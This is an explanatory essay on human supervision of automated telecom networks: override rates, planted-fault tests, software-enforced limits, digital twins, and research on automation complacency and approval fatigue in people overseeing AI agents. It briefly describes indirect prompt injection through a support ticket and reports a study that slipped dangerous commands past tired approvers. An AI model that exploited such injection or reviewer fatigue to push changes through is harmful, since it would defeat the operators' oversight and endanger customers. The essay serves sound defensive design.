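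If a wrong override prolongs an outage for 500 customers by ten minutes, it adds 5,000 customer-minutes of lost service. To justify stepping in, an automation error must then cause a loss of about 42,000 customer-minutes, as when 1,400 customers lose service for half an hour. A bad routing policy could easily do that much damage, but a bad antenna tilt rarely will. This favours letting operators step in freely on routing while discouraging them from correcting individual antennas. It also favours overrides that do little harm when they are mistaken, such as pausing a loop for two minutes to make a phone call, which is usually less disruptive than shutting it down.

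Better automation makes the condition harder to meet. If the error rate falls to 0.01% and the operators behave as before, they catch an average of 0.6 errors but still make about 50 wrong overrides, so H must be more than about 83 times C. Supervision remains worthwhile only if the rare errors are very harmful or the operators learn to override fewer correct actions.

### What a low override rate can mean

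Now suppose that the operators are inattentive. They catch only 10% of errors, but they also override only 0.05% of correct actions because they seldom intervene. The table compares them with the attentive operators above and with a control room that has better automation and few wrong overrides. All figures are illustrative averages per 10,000 actions.

| Control room | Errors | Caught | Missed | Wrong overrides | Override rate |
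|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operators | 10 | 6 | 4 | about 50 | 0.56% |
| Inattentive operators | 10 | 1 | 9 | about 5 | 0.06% |
| Better automation, few wrong overrides | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | about 5 | 0.06% |

The control room with inattentive operators and the one with better automation have nearly identical override rates, so a manager who saw only that rate could not tell them apart, even though the inattentive operators miss more than 20 times as many errors.

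Inattention lowers the threshold at which overrides do more good than harm, so that H needs to be only about five times C. When H is between about five and nine times C, the inattentive operators produce the better result because they intervene less. The attentive operators do better when errors are much more harmful than wrong overrides. If H is 20 times C, they save the equivalent of 70 wrong overrides on balance, while the inattentive ones save only 15.

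Persistent, an engineering firm that helps telecom companies reach level 4, treats an override rate below 3% in the control room as a prerequisite. It calls this "the empirical signal that operational trust has been established". A low rate does suggest that operators trust the automation in the sense of leaving it alone, but it is poor evidence that they should. All three control rooms in the table have rates well below 3%. With only 10 errors to catch, operators could reach 3% only by wrongly overriding about 290 correct actions.

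Persistent's 3% override threshold can hide many errors when the software is less accurate. Persistent also requires the software's root-cause analysis to achieve an F1 score above 88%. An F1 score combines the share of the software's findings that are correct with the share of real causes that it finds. If both shares are 88%, about 12% of the causes it names are wrong. If the software acted on 10,000 such diagnoses, about 1,200 actions would rest on a wrong cause, and operators who overrode fewer than 3% of all actions would let at least 900 of those through. Some would do no harm, since a restart can cure a misdiagnosed fault, and a careful design would refer doubtful cases to a person. Even so, hundreds of misdiagnoses could go unchallenged while both thresholds were met.

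Persistent's conditions for further automation include a low override rate, a readable record of every automated decision, and more than six months of closed-loop operation with few false positives. The last two provide more direct evidence about the software than the override rate does. Requiring a low override rate may also teach operators that stepping in counts against the project, and make them hesitate over overrides they should make.

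### Testing operators with planted faults

To interpret an override rate, a company has to know how many errors the operators missed. Engineers could check a random sample of the actions that nobody overrode, but this is slow when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would have to examine about 3,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding even one.

A faster way is to plant faults, much as a company can test reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals. Airport security does this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and records whether the screener reports them. Planting a fault is harder under supervision than under approval, because a supervising operator has to see an action that appears to have already happened, with matching measurements. If she steps in, the software must also keep her commands from reaching the real network.

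A simulated copy of the network is therefore the safest place for the test. Persistent considers a live simulation necessary at level 4 so that the AI can check an action before executing it. The same simulation could show operators planted faults. The AI4REALNET project has software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures in simulated networks to test how well the AI handles them. Similar software could test the people supervising the AI.

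Suppose the company plants 20 faults over several months. The attentive operators should catch about 12 of them and the inattentive ones about two. Chance is unlikely to hide a difference this large, since operators who catch 60% of errors on average would catch four or fewer out of 20 in only about one in 3,000 such tests. The company can then estimate the number of real errors by dividing the number that operators caught by their catch rate on planted faults. That gives 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 for the attentive operators and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for the inattentive ones, although an estimate based on a single caught error is very rough. In the control room with better automation, a high catch rate on planted faults would show that the low override rate did not come from inattention.

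Operators could also pass by stopping everything that looked unusual, so the company should include some unusual but correct actions in the test and have engineers review real overrides to see how many were mistaken. With 56 overrides in 10,000 actions, that review would be manageable.

The catch rate in such a test is probably higher than in ordinary work, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Companies can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and those may be easier to recognise than a real surprise. Frequent tests also change what operators expect. If a company planted 20 errors among 10,000 actions that already contained 10 real ones, two-thirds of the errors would be tests, and operators might watch more carefully than usual.

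After a poor result, the company can try to make operators more attentive. TeckNexus' *Private Network* recommends measures against rubber-stamping, including rotating reviewers and limiting how much each one checks. If operators still miss most planted faults of a particular kind, the company should not rely on supervision to stop real ones. It has to require approval for those actions or restrict what the software can do.

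## The case for limits set in advance and enforced by software

Limits on what software can do work even when no operator is paying attention, and some engineers think they should be the main form of human control over networks. People usually make better decisions in advance, when they have time to read old incident reports, ask the maintenance crews and test a limit on last month's data. An operator deciding during an incident may have only a few minutes and a screen full of alarms. People can't intervene in a decision that takes 10 milliseconds, so for the fastest control loops they have to exercise their judgement before the loop starts.

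Cloud companies also have little downtime to spare. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Google protects the networks inside its data centres, says a zone (one or more neighbouring clusters of servers) can tolerate about four minutes of downtime a month. A zone will therefore almost certainly miss its availability target if a failure needs human intervention. The paper gives that target as 99.9%, but this would allow about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Four minutes corresponds to 99.99%. The argument is strong if the target is 99.99%, but at 99.9% a prompt operator could often fix the fault in time.

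### Permitted actions and rate limits

At least 58% of the outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 came from management operations, such as upgrades, repairs and capacity expansions. Engineers already knew practices that would have prevented many of these outages, but hundreds of people in dozens of teams did not follow them consistently. Google therefore built CAPA, which puts a thin "regulation layer" of software between the programs that plan changes and the equipment that carries traffic. Only this layer can send management commands to the equipment.

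Suppose a planning program is adding capacity to the links between a data centre and Google's long-distance network. Those links form four groups, each with its own power, cooling and controller. The program first submits a request to drain one group, which means moving traffic off it. The regulation layer checks that the program has permission, that too many drains are not already under way across Google's data centres, and that the remaining links can carry the traffic. If the four groups are equal and the traffic needs 60% of their total capacity, one drain is acceptable because it leaves 75%. A second would leave 50%, so it has to wait until the first group is back in service. The layer accepts the capacity change only after the drain, and can reverse it if the network's health declines.

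Draining first protects customers from unpredicted side effects, because the equipment is carrying no traffic when they occur. The capacity rule deals with small changes that add up. In a mobile network, a similar rule could forbid a station to sleep unless a neighbour that is awake covers its area, so that two hundred harmless-looking decisions could not together leave a region without coverage.

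These checks also work at volumes that would overwhelm human reviewers. Google repairs hardware in an average cluster once every 35 minutes, so a company with 100 such clusters would make about 4,100 repairs a day.

The total duration of incidents related to management operations, adjusted for the size of Google's network, fell by 82% over five years. Liu and colleagues credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was Google's main investment in reliability. That is plausible, although Google had no comparable network without CAPA to measure against. They also judge that CAPA could have prevented or reduced 84% of the relevant past outages, but this is weaker evidence because the designers were assessing their own system in hindsight.

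### Staged rollout

A rate limit spreads a change over time, and a staged rollout adds a health check between the steps. How much this helps depends on how soon a fault shows. Suppose a company updates 100 zones, starting a new one every half hour. If the new version fails within 20 minutes, only one zone is affected. If a memory leak takes just under three hours to cause failures, the update will have reached six zones by then. A leak that takes three days will affect all 100 zones, because the rollout finishes in about two days.

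Liu and colleagues argue that gradual rollout does not improve safety by itself. Without close monitoring throughout, service can get steadily worse while the rollout continues, which they call a "slow wreck". Waiting longer between steps would catch more faults but delay urgent security fixes.

Google's *The Zero Touch Network* (2016) argues that continuous small changes produce a more robust network than rare large ones. Small changes are generally easier to reverse, and when something breaks there are fewer possible causes to examine. CAPA puts the limits in one place, where people who want fewer outages and people who want faster changes can argue over the same numbers, but it does not remove the conflict between speed and safety.

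### Testing in a digital twin

A digital twin is a software model of a network that is regularly updated with data from the real one. A company can test a change on the twin before making it on the real network. Google launched AI agents in March 2026 to help telecom companies build and maintain such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s newest AI agents bring telcos a step closer* (2026). In the earlier example of two routers serving a city, the twin could replay the evening's traffic with one router switched off and show whether the other became overloaded.

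Belter and Głąbowski point out that a twin can predict a change's effects without settling whether the company should allow it. The twin might correctly predict that a restart will interrupt calls for 40 seconds, but whether that is acceptable during a flood depends on a limit that somebody has set.

The prediction may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that a twin which no longer matches the network can give a false sense of reliability. If technicians moved a cable this morning and the twin still has yesterday's layout, a test on the twin could pass a change that disconnects a hospital. A company can reduce this risk by rejecting tests that use old data and checking whether the twin reproduces the network's current traffic. Zhang and colleagues also propose replaying past incidents to measure how stale or missing data distort the system's picture of the network.

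### A simple controller in reserve

Some controllers learn their behaviour from data and adjust the network continuously. Engineers cannot list everything such a controller might do, so they cannot fully check it in advance. The Simplex design addresses this by pairing the learned controller with a simpler one that they can check.

The complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. If the system approaches a danger threshold, the monitor must hand control to the simple controller early enough for it to recover the system. Engineers therefore need to know where the danger begins and how close the system can get to it and still recover.

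In a mobile network, a learned controller might adjust power and antenna tilt freely as long as every area keeps a minimum signal. When the signal in one area falls towards that minimum, a simpler controller restores the last settings that engineers approved. Those settings may waste energy or serve fewer customers, but engineers can test them thoroughly.

Belter and Głąbowski describe two extensions of the design. Neural Simplex uses a neural network as the complex controller and a formally verified controller as the backup. Distributed Simplex gives each of several interacting controllers its own safety mechanism, and the safety of the whole system follows from the combination of these local guarantees. Neither fully solves the problem for a telecom network, where separately developed controllers work at different speeds and compete for the same resources.

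Google uses a related idea for routing. Its data centres normally exchange routes with the wider network through BGP, the protocol networks use to share which destinations they can reach. If BGP fails, the border routers keep forwarding traffic along routes that engineers programmed in advance. These routes may be less efficient, but many packets still arrive as long as a working path exists.

### Separating proposals from execution

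Large language models make it easier to propose changes, including bad ones. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, argued in August 2026 that a model which proposes a change should not also have authority to put it into effect. They distinguish the proposal from "commit authority", the power to approve it for the live network, and from "governed execution", the controlled process that carries it out.

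Suppose a language model reads the error logs and proposes moving the city's traffic to the second router. It has to write the proposal in a form that other software can check. That software tests whether the commands are valid, comply with company policy and keep every site reachable. If a check fails, the proposal goes back to the model with the reasons. If the proposal passes and is authorised, the company's existing controllers apply it, in stages where appropriate, and monitor the result so they can reverse the change.

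This resembles the approval gate described earlier, except that either a person or an established authorisation process can hold commit authority. A company could therefore let software approve routine changes within preset limits and send the rest to an operator.

The separation also helps against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. An instruction planted in a support ticket, for example, might lead the model to propose opening a firewall. A separate check that never reads the ticket can still refuse the proposal, if the model has no credentials to bypass the check.

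Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving language-model agents end-to-end authority over live networks. They review several systems, including Confucius, which has been in production for two years and has more than 60 applications. Before Confucius executes operations that may change the network, it verifies and validates them. Its two years of use suggest that separating these checks from execution is practical, but do not show how many harmful changes the checks stopped.

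### When safe decisions conflict

A proposal can pass every check and still become dangerous because of what another control loop does. Google had this problem when several teams changed the same network at once. *Change Management in Physical Network Lifecycle Automation* reports that conflicts between parallel changes cause outages and that avoiding the conflicts requires automated support.

Belter and Głąbowski (September 2026) propose tracking the assumptions behind each decision. In their example, a radio network has three loops. One saves energy, one predicts traffic and adds capacity, and one protects service quality. Traffic is low, so the energy loop decides to switch off carrier X, a block of radio frequencies carrying part of the traffic. The decision rests on the assumptions that demand will stay below a threshold, that the remaining capacity will be enough, and that no other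 loop needs the carrier. These assumptions hold at time t₀, and the software accepts the decision. Before it takes effect, the capacity loop predicts a surge in demand. By time t₁ the decision is no longer valid, even though the energy loop worked correctly.

As an invented example, suppose the station has two carriers that can each serve 100 customers, and only 60 customers are connected, so one carrier is enough. Then a football match ends nearby and the forecast rises to 150 customers. Switching off carrier X would leave 50 of them without service. Belter and Głąbowski's assurance layer, which checks decisions from all the loops, would replace the command with one that only reduces the carrier's power. If carrier X can still serve 60 customers at reduced power, the station can serve 160 in total and still save some energy.

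In their notation, a decision d consists of an action a, its assumptions α and its dependencies δ, meaning the resources, constraints and other loops it relies on. Its validity can change with time t:

Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

The network's current state must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must be unchanged or within acceptable limits. The software must repeat this test when conditions change.

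The assumptions behind a neural network's decision are difficult to find because its internal reasoning is hard to read. Belter and Głąbowski would start with the company's own limits and a record of the network's state when the decision was made. Explanation tools might identify which measurements influenced the decision, and past results might show the conditions in which similar decisions worked. If the information is incomplete, the software initially treats the decision as valid only while the recorded conditions remain the same.

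When two decisions conflict, the assurance layer can modify, delay or reject one of them, or reverse it if it has already taken effect. In the example, it would switch carrier X back on if the forecast arrived too late to prevent the shutdown. The choice depends on priorities people set beforehand, such as putting service ahead of energy savings at busy times. It also depends on how much harm the conflict could cause, whether the action can be reversed and how much time remains. If time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority action.

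These checks must fit into the same cycle as the decision and its execution. If a loop has 100 milliseconds and spends 50 deciding and 20 executing, 30 remain for checking. Comparing every pair among 20 loops takes 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 comparisons, or 95 milliseconds at half a millisecond each. If only five loops affect carrier X, the software needs 10 comparisons and can finish in five milliseconds. This shorter check depends on an accurate map of which loops affect which resources.

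Belter and Głąbowski have not yet tested the design. They also leave open what to do when two conflicting loops are equally critical, and someone would have to decide that before the software could enforce it.

### Taking people out of live operation

Some supporters of preset limits want to remove people from live operation entirely. *The Zero Touch Network* describes a network in which people state what they want it to achieve and do nothing more. Software works out the changes, refuses those that break policy, and stops and reverses any that cause unintended behaviour. Google has since aimed for level 5 autonomy on its two-million-mile fibre network, with AI agents responsible for everything from capacity planning to finding the causes of faults, according to Fierce Network's *Google wants to make its 2M-mile fiber network fully autonomous*.

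Human error helps to explain the appeal of limits enforced by software. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) estimates that between two-thirds and four-fifths of major IT and data-centre outages involve some human error. In its survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages over the past three years. Among respondents to a related question, 59% selected staff failing to follow procedures, the most common answer. Software can enforce a procedure on every change, including those a tired employee would rush.

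Human error causes a smaller share of major incidents in European telecom networks. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, attribute 19% of 188 major incidents to it. Those incidents accounted for 402 million lost user-hours, or 23% of the total, and faulty software changes were involved in 341 million of those hours.

These figures support limits on changes more strongly than they support removing operators. A faulty software change may come from an engineer who prepared an update, and engineers would still write the software for a fully autonomous network. Cable cuts featured in 40% of the European incidents that Naydenov and colleagues attribute to human error, and removing operators would not stop excavators from cutting cables. System failures caused 60% of all the European incidents. Uptime Institute adds that automation improves recovery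 but increases the risk of configuration errors and cascading failures. A defect in automated network management set off the Amazon Web Services outage of late 2025. Outage statistics also leave out the failures that operators prevented, so they cannot show how a network would perform without operators.

There is more direct evidence that software can repair some faults faster. In *From Automated to Autonomous*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that operations with a person in the loop struggle with the complexity of modern networks. Their system uses AI agents to diagnose urgent faults and apply remedies that people have validated beforehand. If a hard limit is breached, the system pauses its other goals until it has fixed the fault.

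The researchers tested the system on a fault that made the equipment managing phones' access to the network unreachable. Resolving it manually took 36 minutes, a conventional script took 17 and the agents took five. Almost all of the improvement came from faster diagnosis, which took three minutes instead of 30. For a shortage of session capacity, the total time fell only from 21 minutes to 12, because the repair itself took ten minutes in both cases. Several of the researchers work for AsiaInfo, a telecom software supplier. The tests covered three typical faults, so they provide little evidence about how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

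### Unforeseen cases and changes to the limits

Preset limits, such as the work-permit rule for the base stations, cover only the dangers someone thought of in advance. If nobody had written that rule, tracking assumptions would not protect the crew either, because no loop would have recorded the assumption that nobody is on the mast.

A sensible limit can also become harmful in an emergency. If a flood destroys half the links in a region, a rule that protects the remaining capacity may prevent technicians from draining a failing router to replace it. Somebody has to be able to relax the rule, and must then make the kind of hurried decision that preset limits were supposed to avoid. A mistaken limit can also do more damage than a mistaken operator, because the software may enforce it across the whole network.

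Supporters can reply that limits need not name every fault. Google's rule about draining equipment first protects against many kinds of side effect. Software can also stop a rollout when customers' requests begin to fail, whatever the cause, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements detect harm only once it has started. These measurements also miss the danger to the crew on the mast, whose exposure does not affect customers' connections. That risk needs its own rule, and a cautious one would leave the mast's power unchanged whenever the permit system stopped responding.

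Companies can also prepare for changes to the limits. An engineer might write a flood setting in advance that reduces the required spare capacity from 25% to 10%. During a flood, the operator would choose this setting for one region, a second person would confirm it, and the software would restore the normal limit after two hours unless they renewed the flood setting. Permanent changes could be tested on a digital twin and rolled out in stages, like any other update.

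Prepared settings make an emergency decision easier, but they don't cover every emergency. Liu and colleagues report incidents where CAPA did not help, despite years of work on it. A company that relies on preset limits therefore still needs people who understand those limits and have the authority to change them. If it has removed those people from live operation, it will have to find them after the limits have failed.

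## The case that people supervise reliable automation badly

Even when a company keeps people in live operation, years of successful automation may weaken their knowledge of the network. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Researchers who study AI agents still start from her argument.

### What automation leaves to the operator

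Designers who think of the operator as slow and unreliable automate as much as possible and leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, she has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that the routine work, now automated, was what made her able to do both.

Manual skill fades without use. When experienced plant operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may do the same. Suppose the operator in the base-station example has not set transmit power by hand for three years. If calls in the suburb keep failing after she takes over, she may not know whether the network has a second fault or she has tilted an antenna too far.

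An operator's understanding of how the network behaves also fades. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching cannot replace it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

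The operator also loses track of what is happening now. Staff who ran plants manually used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from software in an emergency lacks that preparation when something unusual is probably wrong. She needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but is likely to have neither.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can do this job, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a control loop that raises a station's power as its antenna degrades will hold coverage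 steady until power reaches its maximum. Until then, an operator who watches only coverage will see nothing wrong.

Another reason Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible" is that an operator cannot recompute the software's decisions as they happen, so she can only judge whether they look acceptable. The company installed the software because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to check decisions it was not good enough to make. This argument is strong for a problem like choosing antenna settings across hundreds of cells. It is weaker where the operator knows something the software does not. For example, an operator who knows that a crew is on the mast can reject a power increase without being better at calculation than the software.

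### Complacency, automation bias and lost awareness

An operator can miss an error in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. For example, after months of sound antenna changes by an automated control loop, an operator might stop opening the coverage map. If the loop then tilts an antenna the wrong way, she will miss the evidence on the map.

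Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Suppose an operator looks at a fault that the software attributes to a failed radio unit, while a message from a technician says that the whole site has lost power. She believes the software and sends a crew with a new radio unit. The bias can also lead her to do nothing, if she takes the absence of a warning as proof that all is well.

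Situation awareness is knowing the present state of the network, what it means and what is likely to follow. Gawron (2019) calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of complacency research for the American research organisation MITRE. An operator who has lost awareness may check carefully and still miss the error. For example, she sees the software put a station to sleep and thinks this is normal because she doesn't know that the neighbouring station has been out of service since noon.

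Complacency and automation bias overlap, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that attention plays a central role in both. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. The effect on teams weakens the case for the rule that two people must approve the most serious changes, since both may defer to the same recommendation.

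Gawron describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported to an American aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, and the most common reason was that another task had distracted the crew.

### Experiments on monitoring and recovery

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

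After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those using automation with varying reliability. In a further test where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This fits the aviation incidents, since attention seems to have gone to the competing tasks. It fits poorly with a simple reading of Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although the 30-minute sessions were too short to test what happens beyond it. For a control room, the result suggests that an operator who also answers telephones and writes reports is a much weaker check than one who only watches.

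After noticing a failure, the operator still has to recover from it. A 1995 experiment automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. When people kept more control over the task, they lost less situation awareness, and the researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

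*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with different divisions of these steps between person and computer. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people who had relied on it for that step recovered worse. Performance was also worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which is a problem for designs that present joint working as a safe compromise.

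A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action the machine does. Because the experiments used different tasks and measures, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance is better with more automation in every pair, tau is +1. If it is better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. If it is worse in all three, tau is −1.

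| Measure, as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to bring better routine work, lower workload and worse recovery. Tau measures how consistently the results point one way, so −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The results were mixed. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found that it got worse, while six of the eleven on situation awareness found either no loss or a gain. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such results predict how people perform in complex workplaces.

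The trade-off was largest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that included this change, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery. In the 1999 experiment, however, automating the choice of action raised situation awareness, and the harm to recovery came from automating execution.

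If the boundary is real, network companies cross it when they move from level 2 to level 3, as many are now doing. Their staff may also lack training that exposes them to a first failure of the automation before they meet one at work. None of the 18 experiments included such training.

### Whether AI agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and the person overseeing it is usually trying to get other work done. The agent's repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that would have given that person practice in finding evidence and questioning answers.

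The paper adds a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider, which is that reviewers' declining attention could shape the system they are supposed to correct. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI models. If a tired reviewer accepts a plan because it reads smoothly, that approval may count as a success in training, and later versions may produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim.

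Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not measure these effects themselves. They draw on experiments about overreliance, interviews with developers and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those findings support parts of the argument. From them, the paper infers that months of overseeing agents erode a person's ability to oversee them, and it presents the training loop as a potential one. The essay-writing experiment is slight evidence about whether a network engineer will forget how to diagnose a routing fault.

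Approval fatigue has more direct support. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports an experiment on its programming agent, in which users approve commands before the agent runs them. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid professional testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that fall may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were quicker to click from the start.

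The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an operator whose mistake could disconnect a city. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check by default. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, or about 5%, so they would have added little as a second line of defence. A network company that lets software approve most changes and relies on people to catch the errors it misses should not assume that people and software will miss different errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

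Some users respond to repeated requests for approval by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and concludes that sending more actions for review can make a system less safe.

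### Errors that look like success

People miss errors even when they have only a few results to check, so fatigue is not the only problem. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not prove the code correct.

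Participants readily identified failures that the checks exposed, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 they failed to resolve, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so a company could not identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. Participants who knew the programming language better resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship. These results support Bainbridge's concern about skill, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

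A visible failure briefly made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty. A control room might see the same pattern after an outage, with a few days of close checking before old habits return.

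Better displays have helped less than hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log when it said the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. In a task comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

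The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An operator could make the same mistake with a network agent that lists sensible diagnostic steps but carries one out badly.

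### When checking less is sensible

Critics of this research can say that people are right to check reliable automation less. Checking takes time, and an operator who examined every sound decision would neglect other work. Let p again be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that a check reveals the error, and k the minutes that the check takes. If L is the harm avoided by catching the error, expressed as the minutes of operator time that the company would spend to avoid it, a check is worthwhile when

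p·q·L > k

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a check catches 60% of errors and each check takes two minutes. Checking every action is then worthwhile only if an error would do harm equivalent to more than about 56 hours of work. A routing error that cuts off a city easily passes that threshold, but a slightly wrong antenna tilt does not. If the software improves until one action in 10,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to about 556 hours, so checking less as automation improves can be good judgement.

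People do seem to adjust their effort in this way. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when stakes were low or the system had been doing well. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan is a better place to intervene because it determines many later commands.

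Proving complacency therefore takes evidence that people checked less than the error rate and the stakes justified, not just that they missed an error. One sign would be that they don't check more when errors become more common. If a faulty update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, the threshold in the example falls from 56 hours to under three, and operators who continue as before are checking too little. Another sign would be that they give a routing change no more attention than an antenna tilt.

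By this standard the experiments vary in strength. Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, so clicking through may have been a reasonable use of their time. In the 1993 experiment, the participants whose automation varied in reliability showed that people could steer, manage fuel and still notice more failures. Showing that the others were complacent would also require evidence that the extra monitoring did not harm the manual tasks more than it improved failure detection. Dissanayake and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of complacency. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so a single correct result gave participants little reason to relax, but they seem to have relaxed anyway.

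The objection bears on whether operators are to blame, but it does much less to show that supervision is an effective safeguard. An operator who sensibly checks a random 5% of low-risk actions, and finds 60% of the errors in that sample, catches 3% of all errors. The other 97% get through even though she has done nothing wrong. Because she already checks sensibly, telling her to be more vigilant would be pointless, but a tool that cut the time for each check from two minutes to ten seconds would make many more actions worth checking.

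### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, or making people think before they can accept an answer. In one version, the operator records her own diagnosis of a fault before the software shows its own. This works against automation bias by giving her something to compare with the recommendation. In another, when she faces an important decision, she has to say what evidence would change her mind. Both take time, so they suit a planned change to the city's routers better than an outage in progress. The paper acknowledges that users may dislike them.

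Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. A company might have each operator diagnose and repair every tenth routine fault herself. Customers affected by those faults would wait a little longer, but the operator would keep choosing and carrying out actions, which the laboratory studies associate with better recovery, and she would learn the current state of the network.

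Mitchell and colleagues also favour planting errors and giving anyone who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the automation's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A company can reduce that risk by telling staff that tests occur and revealing each one afterwards, so that they don't blame the software for the planted errors. The tests are still a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

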